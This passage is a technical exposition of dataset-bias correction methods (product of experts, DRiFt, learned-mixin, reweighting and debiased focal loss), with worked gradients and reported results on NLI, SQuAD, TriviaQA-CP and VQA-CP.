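If the bias-only model receives no input, the best it can do is predict the frequency of each class, and PoE becomes an ordinary correction for unequal class sizes. Image classification researchers call this correction Balanced Softmax or logit-adjusted loss, and use it for "long-tailed" datasets, in which a few classes have most of the examples. As *Class Instance Balanced Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2023) describes it, the loss multiplies each class's exponentiated logit by the number of training images of that class.

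If a training set has 900 photos of cats and 100 of lynxes, an ordinarily trained classifier should give "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photo that fits both animals equally well. Dividing the two probabilities by the class frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, and renormalizing gives 0.5 for each. One can also make this correction after ordinary training by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit, which *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives from Bayes' rule.

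PoE can be understood as prior correction with a separate prior for each value of the cue. For example, the prior probability of contradiction is 0.90 for hypotheses containing "nobody" and different for other hypotheses. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) uses a method between ordinary prior correction and PoE. It corrects for the joint frequency of a label and a spurious attribute, such as a bird's species and whether the background is water or land.

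*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment requires p(x | y) to be the same in training and testing. For example, lynxes have to look the same in both. He et al. make the same assumption about g(x), the unbiased part of the input.

### The gradient

Written in terms of the main model's logits z, the PoE loss for an example with correct label y is

$$L = -(z_y + \log b_y) + \log \sum_j b_j\, e^{z_j}$$

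The derivative of the last term with respect to zₖ is bₖe^{zₖ} divided by the whole sum, which is p̂ₖ. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct label and nothing otherwise. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat{p}_k - [k = y]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with the ensemble's probability in place of the main model's. It also has the same form as Hinton's, in which each expert's gradient on the observed data is reduced by its expected gradient under the whole product.

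At the start of training, a main model with uniform predictions has no effect on the ensemble, so p̂ equals b. The gradients for the two examples are:

| Example and loss | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, ordinary | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| **A**, PoE | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| **B**, ordinary | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **B**, PoE | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. Ordinary training therefore pushes the correct logit up with a strength of 0.67 in both examples, while PoE pushes it up with 0.10 in A and 0.95 in B. PoE down-weights biased examples, as papers often note, but it also gives bias-conflicting examples more weight than they get in ordinary training. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* makes the same point about its own loss, which gives larger gradients to examples from minority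 groups.

Amplifying the exceptions cancels the cue. Across the 20 "nobody" examples, the 18 contradictions each push the contradiction logit up by 0.10 and the two exceptions each push it down by 0.90, so the total is zero. Under ordinary training, the same 20 examples push it up by a total of 11.3. If PoE reduced the push from the contradictions without amplifying the exceptions, some of that upward push would remain.

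PoE pushes the main model toward the correct label more strongly than ordinary training does whenever p̂ for that label is smaller than p. This happens when the bias-only model's probability for the correct label is below the average of its three probabilities, weighted by the main model's probabilities. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the threshold is one third.

The difference lasts after the main model has learned the example. Suppose the main model gives entailment 0.90 in B and each other label 0.05. In ordinary training, the gradient on the entailment logit then has a magnitude of only 0.10. In PoE training it is 0.51, because the ensemble still gives entailment only 0.49. The main model has to favor entailment over contradiction by more than 18 to 1 before the ensemble also favors entailment over contradiction.

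PoE also changes the direction of the update. In B, ordinary training pushes the two wrong labels down equally, while PoE pushes down almost only contradiction, the label the cue suggests. A method that only multiplies the loss by a weight cannot change the direction.

The name "product of experts" is sometimes used loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) credits the method to Clark and colleagues but does not multiply the two models' probabilities. It weights the loss on each example by 1/c^1.5, where c is the bias-only model's highest probability, whichever label that is for. In both A and B, c is 0.90, so both get a weight of about 1.17, compared with 5.20 for an example on which the bias-only model is uniform. This down-weights the bias-conflicting example as much as the bias-aligned one, so results from this method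 are not evidence about PoE.

### Fitting the residual

He et al. derived the same loss differently in their method, DRiFt ("Debias by Residual Fitting"). They treat the best predictor on the training data as the sum of the two classifiers' logits, so the debiased classifier's logits are the residual.

Their analysis splits the objective into two parts. Up to a constant, the debiased classifier maximizes, for each example,

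$$\log p_y \;+\; R(x), \qquad R(x) = -\log \sum_k b_k\, p_k$$

The first part is the ordinary objective. The second, called the regularizer R, is large when the two models put their probability on different labels. For a hypothesis with "nobody", R is 0.20 if the main model copies the bias-only model, 1.10 if it is uniform, and 2.38 if it gives entailment 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. R does not depend on the correct label, so it pushes the main model away from the cue in both A and B.

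This splits each pull in the previous table into a part from the ordinary objective and a part from the regularizer. In A, the ordinary objective pulls the contradiction logit up by 0.67 and the regularizer pushes it down by 0.57, leaving a net pull of 0.10. In B, both pull the entailment logit up, the ordinary objective by 0.67 and the regularizer by 0.28.

He et al. show that if the biased classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1, the regularizer's gradient exactly cancels the ordinary one, so the example doesn't update the main model. If the biased classifier predicts a uniform distribution, the regularizer R is constant, and the example contributes the same gradient as in ordinary training. Many examples contribute little, so training converges slowly. They trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

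### A test with planted cues

To control how strong the bias was, He and colleagues added a cue to SNLI that leaks the label. They began each hypothesis with a label followed by "and", such as "entailment and". In the training data, this "cheating feature" was the correct label for a set share of the examples (the cheating rate) and a random label for the rest. In the test data it was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

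The method received no description of the cue. The biased classifier was a BERT model that took the whole hypothesis as input, which imitates the situation of a developer who suspects that the hypothesis contains a bias but hasn't found it. The main models were BERT, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, a recurrent network that takes word order into account.

With ordinary training, a mild cue did little harm, but accuracy fell significantly above a cheating rate of 0.6. At 0.9 it was about 20% below what the same models reached without the cue. BERT lost slightly less accuracy than the other two models. With DRiFt, accuracy fell by at most about 5%, although it was lower than with ordinary training when there was little or no cheating.

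He and colleagues explain both the remaining drop and the lower starting point by comparing DRiFt with an ideal case. A perfect biased classifier would predict every example with a real leak correctly and give uniform predictions on the rest, so training with it would amount to deleting the leaked examples and training normally on the others. When they ran this version, it beat ordinary training throughout but still lost accuracy at high cheating rates because few examples were left. DRiFt with the hypothesis-only classifier did worse than this ideal because that classifier also uses legitimate information in the hypothesis, which the main model then can't fully learn.

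The ideal can't be achieved in practice, since the planted word looks the same whether it was chosen to match the correct label or matches it by chance. Even the ideal fails at a cheating rate of 1, because a perfect biased classifier leaves the main model with a zero gradient on every example. A model trained the ordinary way also guesses on the test set. He and colleagues conclude that such data need new or modified examples.

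Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on MNLI with a bias-only model that saw only the planted token, which matched the label 80% of the time. A recurrent model with ordinary training reached 69.4% accuracy when the token was random at test time, and PoE raised this to 76.3%. The same model trained with random tokens reached 78.9%, so PoE recovered roughly three quarters of the accuracy lost to the cue. Planted tokens are the easiest case for the method, though, because the developer knows the bias exactly and it carries no meaning.

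### Results by choice of biased classifier

On real biases, the result depends heavily on the biased classifier's input. He and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with each of their three biased classifiers and tested it on the three parts of HANS. In the first part, the hypothesis reorders words from the premise. In the second, it is a continuous stretch of the premise (premise "The senator near the lawyer danced", hypothesis "The lawyer danced"). In the third, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (premise "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept", hypothesis "The artist slept").

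The table below gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 66.7 on entailments and 0 on non-entailments. Each cell gives the entailment score followed by the non-entailment score.

| Training method for BERT | Reordered words | Continuous stretch | Grammatical unit |
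|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 |
| DRiFt, handcrafted features | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| Deleting examples, handcrafted features | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 |

DRiFt raised the non-entailment scores in every case without lowering the entailment scores. He et al. consider the handcrafted features the best choice because these capture overlap directly, and the second and third columns support this. The advantage is clearer for the weaker main models. On reordered words, Decomposable Attention's non-entailment score rose from 0.5 to 27.1 with the handcrafted features but only to 1.7 with the hypothesis-only classifier.

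The last row is their baseline, which deletes every training example that the biased classifier gets right and trains normally on the rest. The resulting model nearly always answers "non-entailment". As with the hard splits, deletion probably made the cue predict the opposite label. Deletion also reduced BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data from 84.5% to 51.7%, while PoE reduced it to 81.7%.

The hypothesis-only row is harder to explain. That classifier had captured no overlap bias, yet DRiFt with it raised BERT's score on reordered non-entailments from 7.8 to 79.8, more than the handcrafted features did. In contrast, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' BERT model, trained using PoE with a hypothesis-only classifier, scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% of ordinary training. He and colleagues fine-tuned a whole BERT as the biased classifier, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained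 a small network, which may explain part of the disagreement. Some of it may also be noise, since Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs of BERT on HANS, and He and colleagues give a single figure per setting with no spread. This one row is therefore weak evidence that discounting hypothesis cues also removes reliance on overlap.

Gains were smaller on the stress tests with appended phrases. Entailments are the hard class there because the extra words add negation and reduce overlap. On the negation test, BERT's entailment score was 2.4 with ordinary training and between 4.3 and 17.9 with DRiFt. On the overlap test, it rose only with the hypothesis-only classifier, from 19.2 to 27.5. It fell to 18.3 with the bag-of-words classifier and to 15.0 with the handcrafted features, although He and colleagues describe all the debiased models as improving on entailments.

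The main model must also be able to learn something that the biased classifier can't. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it is little more than a bag-of-words model itself. When He and colleagues trained it against the bag-of-words classifier, its contradiction score on the negation test fell from 47.3 to 21.4. BERT's score barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.7.

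## Learned-mixin

The derivation of PoE assumes that the cue and the rest of the example are independent given the label. This assumption fails whenever something else in the example indicates how reliable the cue is. Suppose hurried annotators write short, careless hypotheses and use "nobody" almost only for contradictions, while careful annotators use it with any label. A model that reads the whole example can learn to recognize careless hypotheses and how strongly "nobody" predicts contradiction in them, but a bias-only model that sees only "nobody" cannot.

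Clark and colleagues built an artificial version of this situation and found that PoE can make the main model predict against the cue rather than ignore it. To address this, they proposed learned-mixin, which computes a factor for each example that sets how much the bias-only model counts.

### Three planted cues

They added tokens to the MNLI hypotheses in three ways. In all three cases, the bias-only model sees only the first token, and the test set has random first tokens.

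- **Indicator.** This is the planted-token test from the previous section, in which a "0", "1" or "2" stands for the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder.** The first token stands for the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly rules out one label and says nothing about the other two.
- **Dependent.** In 80% of the examples, the first token stands for the correct label with 90% probability, and the hypothesis ends in "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1". The last token therefore shows whether the first is reliable, and only the main model sees it.

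In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy with random tokens and the second is accuracy with tokens distributed as in training. The reweighting baseline multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. The last row shows results for a model trained on random tokens, so it can't learn the cue.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
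|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| PoE | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Random tokens in training | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

A model that ignores the token should score the same in both columns, so the gap between them measures how much a model still relies on the token. In the Indicator data, PoE and learned-mixin do equally well, as expected when the independence assumption holds. Reweighting nearly fails in the Excluder data because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so almost all the weights are the same. PoE avoids this because it uses the whole distribution,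 including the low probability of the excluded label. But in the Dependent data, PoE leaves a gap of 13 points, compared with 2 for learned-mixin.

### How PoE over-corrects

One can follow the failure in the Dependent data with a little arithmetic.

1. The bias-only model can't see the last token, so it learns the first token's average reliability. The first token matches the label in about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.79 of the examples. The bias-only model therefore always gives 0.79 to the label the token suggests and about 0.11 to each of the others.
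2. When the last token is "1", the first token is random, and these probabilities are wrong. Judging from the tokens alone, each label should get a third.
3. The training loss is lowest when the ensemble gives each label a third. The bias-only model stays fixed, so the main model has to cancel its 0.79. To do this, it gives the suggested label a probability of 0.06 and each of the others 0.47.
4. At test time the bias-only model is gone, but the main model still subtracts for it. It now predicts against the cue.

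These figures are for a sentence pair that offers no evidence of its own. Most MNLI pairs offer some, so the average effect is milder. Clark and colleagues found that when the last token was "1", their PoE model gave the suggested label 22.5% on average, while an unbiased model would give it 33%.

In the examples ending in "0", the bias-only model instead gives the suggested label too little probability, 0.79 when it should get 0.90. The main model makes up the difference by giving that label 0.55, so it still relies on the cue where the cue is reliable. This probably explains why PoE keeps an accuracy of 85.0% on data with the training cue.

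### The learned factor

Learned-mixin changes the ensemble to

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b), \qquad g(x) = \text{softplus}(w \cdot h)$$

where h is the main model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its logits, and w is a list of weights that it learns along with its other parameters. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), turns any number u into a positive one.

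Each label's ensemble probability is proportional to its main-model probability times its bias-only probability raised to the power g. If g is 0, the bias-only model has no effect and the example contributes as it would in ordinary training. If g is 1, the method is the same as PoE. Values between 0 and 1 soften the bias-only model's prediction, and values above 1 sharpen it.

Clark and colleagues keep g positive so that training can't reverse the bias. If g were −1, the ensemble would favor labels to which the bias-only model gives low probability. The main model could then learn the cue at double strength, and the ensemble would still fit the training data. At test time, the main model would be more biased than an ordinary one.

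In the Dependent data, g was 0.00 for the examples with a random first token and averaged 1.91 for the rest. The main model gave the suggested label 34.5% on the random examples, close to the ideal 33%. The 1.91 is somewhat too high, since a g of about 1.45 would raise the bias-only model's 0.79 to the correct 0.90, while 1.91 raises it to 0.96.

### A factor of zero, and the entropy penalty

The extra freedom has a cost. With enough data and a flexible main model, the main model under learned-mixin approaches

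$$p_k \;\propto\; \frac{p(k \mid x)}{b_k^{\,g(x)}}$$

For any value of g, some main model fits the training data equally well, so the loss does not determine g. On the 20 hypotheses with "nobody", a uniform main model with g = 1 has an average loss of 0.39. A main model that copies the cue, with g = 0, has the same average loss, but it is the biased model that ordinary training produces.

Clark and colleagues found that training does sometimes end up there. On Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension test with added distractor sentences, g averaged 0.13. They therefore add an entropy penalty to the loss and call the result learned-mixin +H:

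$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For three labels, it is 1.10 when all are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability. A factor of zero makes the bias-only part uniform, which gives the largest penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The next table shows this for a bias-only model that gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The last column shows how strongly the main model must favor entailment over contradiction in example B ("The room is empty", "Nobody is in the room") for the ensemble to favor entailment too.

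| g | Bias-only part's probability for contradiction | Entropy | Odds the main model must exceed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 18 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 324 to 1 |

The penalty keeps falling as g rises past 1, so it can push training well past PoE, and the main model may over-correct again. For the vague premise from the previous section, someone without knowledge of annotators' habits would give entailment 0.50 and the other labels 0.25 each. With g = 2, the optimal main model gives contradiction only 0.02. On a challenge set where the cue points to the wrong label, this over-correction raises accuracy.

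The size of λ therefore matters a great deal, and Clark and colleagues chose it on the test set, which they call an important caveat. They could not have used ordinary held-out data, because accuracy there is usually highest without any penalty, and they had no development data with a related but different shift. Their values range from 0.005 on the Excluder and Dependent data to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so there is no obvious default for a new dataset. Learned-mixin without the penalty has nothing to tune, which makes its results easier to trust.

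### Reading comprehension

On the two reading comprehension tasks, almost all of the gain depends on the penalty. Adversarial SQuAD's distractors resemble the question and contain a plausible wrong answer. For TriviaQA-CP, Clark and colleagues removed one kind of question from the trivia dataset and used that kind as the challenge set. The table uses the version of the SQuAD bias-only model that ignores pronouns and numbers. Each cell gives the challenge-set score followed by the in-distribution score. The SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, and the TriviaQA scores are percentages of exact matches.

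| Training method | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, locations | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 / 80.6 | 41.2 / 59.3 | 39.7 / 55.3 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 / 80.6 | 40.1 / 59.2 | 40.0 / 55.4 |
| PoE | 47.2 / 78.6 | 44.4 / 60.0 | 40.6 / 55.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.3 / 80.4 | 41.2 / 61.6 | 41.3 / 56.1 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 51.8 / 75.9 | 47.8 / 57.7 | 44.4 / 54.8 |

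Without the penalty, learned-mixin scores about the same as ordinary training on Adversarial SQuAD, as one would expect when g averages only 0.13. The penalty raises the average g to 5.16. On the TriviaQA-CP location data, it raises the average from 0.25 to 5.01.

On SQuAD, PoE gains 4.6 points on the challenge set and loses 2.0 on ordinary data, while learned-mixin with the penalty gains 9.3 and loses 4.7. The penalty seems to increase both the gain and the loss rather than improve the balance between them. With the simpler bias-only model, which uses all the question's words, the penalized method does worse, gaining 5.8 points and losing 6.5.

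The losses on TriviaQA-CP are smaller, at 1.5 points for locations and 0.4 for people. Clark and colleagues suggest that the gain for people is smaller because the model struggles to distinguish people from other named entities such as organizations, so it may never learn a strong preference against answers that are people.

The factor averages about 5 because the bias-only model for SQuAD scores whole sentences. It is never confident about any single answer, so the factor can scale its predictions up a lot. If the bias-only model gives words in the best-matching sentence twice the probability of words elsewhere, a factor of 5.16 raises that ratio to about 36 to 1.

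Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme case in *Look at the First Sentence*. They trained models on the 28,263 SQuAD examples whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage and tested them on the whole development set. BERT got an F1 score of 37.5, compared with 85.1 after training on the same number of randomly chosen examples. PoE raised the score to 42.2, and learned-mixin raised it to 81.6. The entropy penalty made little difference because g was already large, averaging 7.42.

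Their bias-only model is a table that sets log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. In PoE, this makes a first-sentence word only about 2.7 times as likely as any other word, although the training answers are always in the first sentence. With an exponent of 7.42, it is about 1,700 times as likely. PoE probably failed here because the bias-only model favored the first sentence far too weakly, and the learned factor strengthened that preference. In the Dependent data, by contrast, the factor helped by differing between examples. A single constant factor might have produced most of the gain on these tasks, but neither group reports testing one.

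Learned-mixin had little effect when the data had no strong position cue. On the full SQuAD training set, where answers occur throughout the passage, BERT scored 88.4 with it and 88.6 without. Other language papers have used the same formula. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses it with the penalty, and *Look to the Right* (2022) uses it for another position bias in question answering.

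### Questions about images

Learned-mixin without the penalty gained the most on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images, among the challenge sets that Clark and colleagues used for biases they had not planted. VQA-CP splits an existing dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For questions starting "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The bias-only model uses only the question type. Ordinary training reached 39.2% accuracy and PoE reached 39.9%. Learned-mixin reached 48.7%, and adding the penalty raised this to 52.1%.

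The factor g seems to have tracked the cue's reliability, as its rank correlation with the bias-only model's expected accuracy was 0.77 on the test data. The bias-only model's top answer to questions starting "Is this a" is "no". The factor was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", to which "no" was correct, but 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?" For "How many birds?", asked about a picture of 17 birds, it was 0.17, compared with 5.61 for a question whose answer was the usual "2". The penalty raised all of these values, including the one for the birds, which rose from 0.17 to 1.95.

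Clark and colleagues give no in-distribution score for VQA-CP, and later estimates of the loss in accuracy vary. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering*, reran the penalized method and found that accuracy on VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP was made, fell from 63.5% to 61.6%. With features from LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, it fell from 67.7% to 59.6%. *Visual Perturbation-aware Collaborative Learning for Overcoming the Language Prior Problem* (2022) reports a drop of 7.02% on VQA v2 and attributes it to over-correction by the entropy penalty.

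VQA v2 scores normally come from a separate training run. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), researchers commonly train on VQA-CP and VQA v2 in turn and report the epoch with the best test or validation score on each, a practice it calls flawed. These scores therefore measure how much the method lowers accuracy when a model is trained on VQA v2, not how much accuracy the VQA-CP model lost.

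The gains also do not carry over well to similar tests. On GQA-OOD, which scores common and rare answers separately, Chen and colleagues found that the penalized method scored 44.0%, compared with 47.0% for the same model with ordinary training. It was also worse on rare answers (40.7% against 42.9%). They applied the method only to groups of questions with unevenly distributed answers, which they consider the fairer way to use it. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering*, tested it on VQA v2 questions for which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer, and it scored 34.3%, against 33.9% for ordinary training.

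*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) also found no benefit on its own out-of-distribution test sets, including one based on question types. It argues that the method's success on VQA-CP depends on knowing how that test set was built. This fits the arithmetic above, because a model that over-corrects should do well on a test set that reverses the usual answers and badly on one that only makes them less common.

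### Enforcing independence instead

A year later, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, tried to make the independence assumption true instead of working around it. They train a small model and a large one together, without specifying the bias, and expect the small one to learn the simple patterns. Each model computes a few features, and its own classifier is trained separately to predict the label from them as well as it can. The ensemble multiplies the two predictions and accounts for the class frequencies.

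Multiplying the two models' predictions penalizes any information that both models use. If both have learned that "nobody" means a 0.90 chance of contradiction, their normalized product gives contradiction a probability of about 0.99, which is overconfident and raises the loss. Training can fix this only by removing the cue from one of the models. A small extra loss on the small model's own predictions makes that model keep the cue.

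On VQA-CP with LXMERT, ordinary training scored 57.7%. The ensemble scored 37.3% without the independence constraint and 66.1% with it, so it needed the constraint to beat ordinary training. On NLI with BERT, the constraint hardly mattered. Accuracy on HANS was 64.3% without it and 64.4% with it, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training. Learned-mixin did not beat PoE on HANS, even with the penalty (66.2% against 67.9% for BERT). There is therefore little sign that dependence between the cue and the rest of the example limits PoE on NLI, although it clearly can in data built to have that dependence.

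## Example reweighting and debiased focal loss

PoE and learned-mixin combine the bias-only model's probabilities with the main model's prediction. A simpler family of methods leaves the prediction alone and uses the bias-only model only to set how much each training example counts. If p is the main model's distribution, b the bias-only model's and y the correct label, the loss on an example is

$$L = -\,w(b_y)\,\log p_y$$

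where the weight w falls as the bias-only model's probability for the correct label rises. The weight doesn't depend on the main model's logits, so the gradient on each logit is the ordinary one multiplied by w. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose w.

### Deleting the examples that the bias solves

The crudest weighting gives 0 to every example that the bias-only model classifies correctly and 1 to the rest. This is the deletion baseline of He and colleagues, which also did badly on ordinary SNLI data. BERT scored 90.8% there with ordinary training. It scored 71.2% after deletion with the hypothesis-only classifier, 46.3% with the handcrafted features, and 35.8% with the bag of words, the last barely better than always guessing the most common label.

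Part of the drop in accuracy comes from having less data. If the bag-of-words classifier did as well on the training set as on the test set, deletion left only about 103,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training examples. But a smaller dataset can't explain why ESIM fell to 22.2%, well below random guessing. Of the 20 "nobody" hypotheses used earlier, deletion removes the 18 contradictions and keeps one entailment and one neutral example. The main model then learns from the remaining examples that "nobody" rules out contradiction.

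Deletion also ignores how confident the bias-only model is. With three labels, a top probability of 0.36 can be enough to remove an example, although it is hardly evidence of a bias. Even so, deletion with the hypothesis-only classifier gave BERT a non-entailment score of 72.2 on the part of HANS where the hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise, higher than any version of DRiFt.

### One minus the bias-only probability

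The reweighting baseline of Clark and colleagues weights each example by 1 − b_y. Example A ("Nobody is sleeping", a contradiction) gets a weight of 0.10, and example B ("Nobody is in the room", an entailment) gets 0.95.

After reweighting, the 18 contradictions among the 20 "nobody" hypotheses have a total weight of 1.8, and the two exceptions have a total of 1.9. Contradiction's share of the weight falls from 90% to 49%, and the other two labels have 26% each, so the cue still favors contradiction, but much less.

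With two labels, this weight would balance the cue exactly. If a cue goes with one label 90% of the time, the common label has a share of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1, and the rare label has a share of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9, so both have the same total weight. With three labels, the two rarer labels split about half of the total weight, so the cue still favors the common label.

### Balancing phrases directly

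Schuster and colleagues computed weights for FEVER without training a bias-only classifier. They wanted weights under which no word or short phrase in a claim predicts the label, so they gave each training example i an extra weight α_i, which cannot be negative, and defined the bias of phrase j towards label c as the label's weighted share of the claims containing the phrase:

$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i \,\ni\, j} (1+\alpha_i)\,[y_i = c]}{\sum_{i \,\ni\, j} (1+\alpha_i)}$$

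Both sums run over the claims that contain the phrase. Before training the main model, they chose the α values that minimize

$$\sum_j \max_c\, b_j^c \;+\; \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term is smallest when every phrase is split evenly among the three labels, and the second keeps the extra weights from growing too large. The main model then trains with each example's loss multiplied by 1 + α_i.

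If the "refutes" claims containing "did not" keep a weight of 1, the other claims with that phrase need a weight of about 9.8 each to bring the share of "refutes" down to a third. A claim usually contains several phrases, so its weight has to be a compromise among them. The optimization still came close to the target, reducing the weighted share of "refutes" from 0.83 to 0.35 for "did not", from 0.90 to 0.33 for "yet to" and from 0.88 to 0.33 for "failed to".

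This approach lets a developer check before training whether the cue is gone from the weighted data. However, it covers only cues that are phrases, and BERT gained only about three points on FEVER-Symmetric, so reweighting against these phrases did not fix most of the problem.

### From focal loss to debiased focal loss

Debiased focal loss adapts a loss function from object detection. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, were training detectors that check 10,000 to 100,000 candidate locations in each image, only a few of which contain an object. The detector soon classifies most of the background correctly, but each of those locations still adds a little to the loss, and together they drown out the objects. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label:

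$$FL = -(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Suppose a detector assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label at each of 1,000 background locations in an image, and probability 0.1 to the correct label for the one object. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes 105 to the loss and the object 2.3. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the background contributes 1.05 and the object 1.87. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best.

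Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replaced the main model's probability in the factor with the bias-only model's:

$$DFL = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Debiased focal loss (DFL) treats an example as easy if the bias cue alone predicts its label, whether or not the main model has learned it. Focal loss instead treats an example as easy if the model being trained already gets it right, for whatever reason. Under focal loss, a bias-conflicting example therefore loses its extra influence once the model has memorized it, and a bias-aligned example keeps its full influence for as long as the model gets it wrong.

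Debiased focal loss trains the main and bias-only models together, so the weights change during training. When γ is 2, a bias-only model that predicts uniformly over three classes gives every example a weight of 0.44, and the weights begin to differ only as that model learns the cue. Clark and colleagues' weight, 1 − b_y, is the special case with γ = 1.

The table compares the weightings on the "nobody" examples. The last row, the inverse of the bias-only probability, is there for comparison.

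| Weight | A | B | Contradiction's share of the weight on the 20 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Deletion | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 − b_y | 0.10 | 0.95 | 49% |
| (1 − b_y)² | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 1 / b_y | 1.11 | 20 | 33% |

DFL with γ = 2 over-corrects for the cue "nobody", which becomes evidence against contradiction in the weighted data. A γ of about 1.28 would split the weight evenly.

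One can see the same effect in the solution that training approaches. For a given input, the average weighted loss is lowest when

$$p_k \;\propto\; p(k \mid x)\; w(b_k)$$

Weighting each example by the inverse of the bias-only model's probability for the correct label gives the same solution as PoE. For the vague premise from the PoE section, this solution gives contradiction a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.39 under simple reweighting and 0.06 under DFL. As with PoE, none of these weights changes the solution when the premise determines the label.

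The inverse weight makes training depend heavily on a few examples, although it looks better in principle. If the one entailment among the 20 is mislabeled, it counts 20 times. The weights 1 − b_y and (1 − b_y)² never exceed 1, which limits the damage, but they also give mislabeled examples more weight than correctly labeled ones.

### What a single weight leaves out

PoE changes the gradient in ways that a weight cannot, because the gradient depends on both models' predictions for that example. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the correct label's logit in four situations. In the second and fourth rows, the main model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each, which is wrong for A and right for B.

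| Example and main model | Ordinary | 1 − b_y | DFL, γ = 2 | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, uniform | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| A, confident in entailment | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| B, uniform | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B, confident in entailment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The second row shows the main risk of DFL. When the main model gets a bias-aligned example badly wrong, PoE restores about half of the ordinary gradient, but DFL leaves a hundredth of it. A main model trained with DFL can therefore stay wrong on easy examples, while PoE corrects these errors once the main model's prediction is far enough from the cue. The last row shows the opposite case, in which the main model has already learned B. Reweighting then largely stops training the model on B, but PoE continues.

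The weight also doesn't depend on how the bias-only model spreads its probability over the wrong labels. In B the model gives contradiction 0.90 and neutral 0.05, but the weight would be the same if it gave each 0.475. At the start of training, PoE would push contradiction down with a strength of 0.90 in the first case and both labels down with a strength of 0.475 each in the second.

### When weights are not enough

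Reweighting nearly failed on the Excluder data, whose planted token almost rules out one label, because the weights do not depend on how the bias-only model divides probability among the wrong labels. The 97% of examples with other labels get a weight of 0.515 and the 3% with the excluded label get 0.97, which raises the excluded label's share of the total weight only from 3% to 5.5%.

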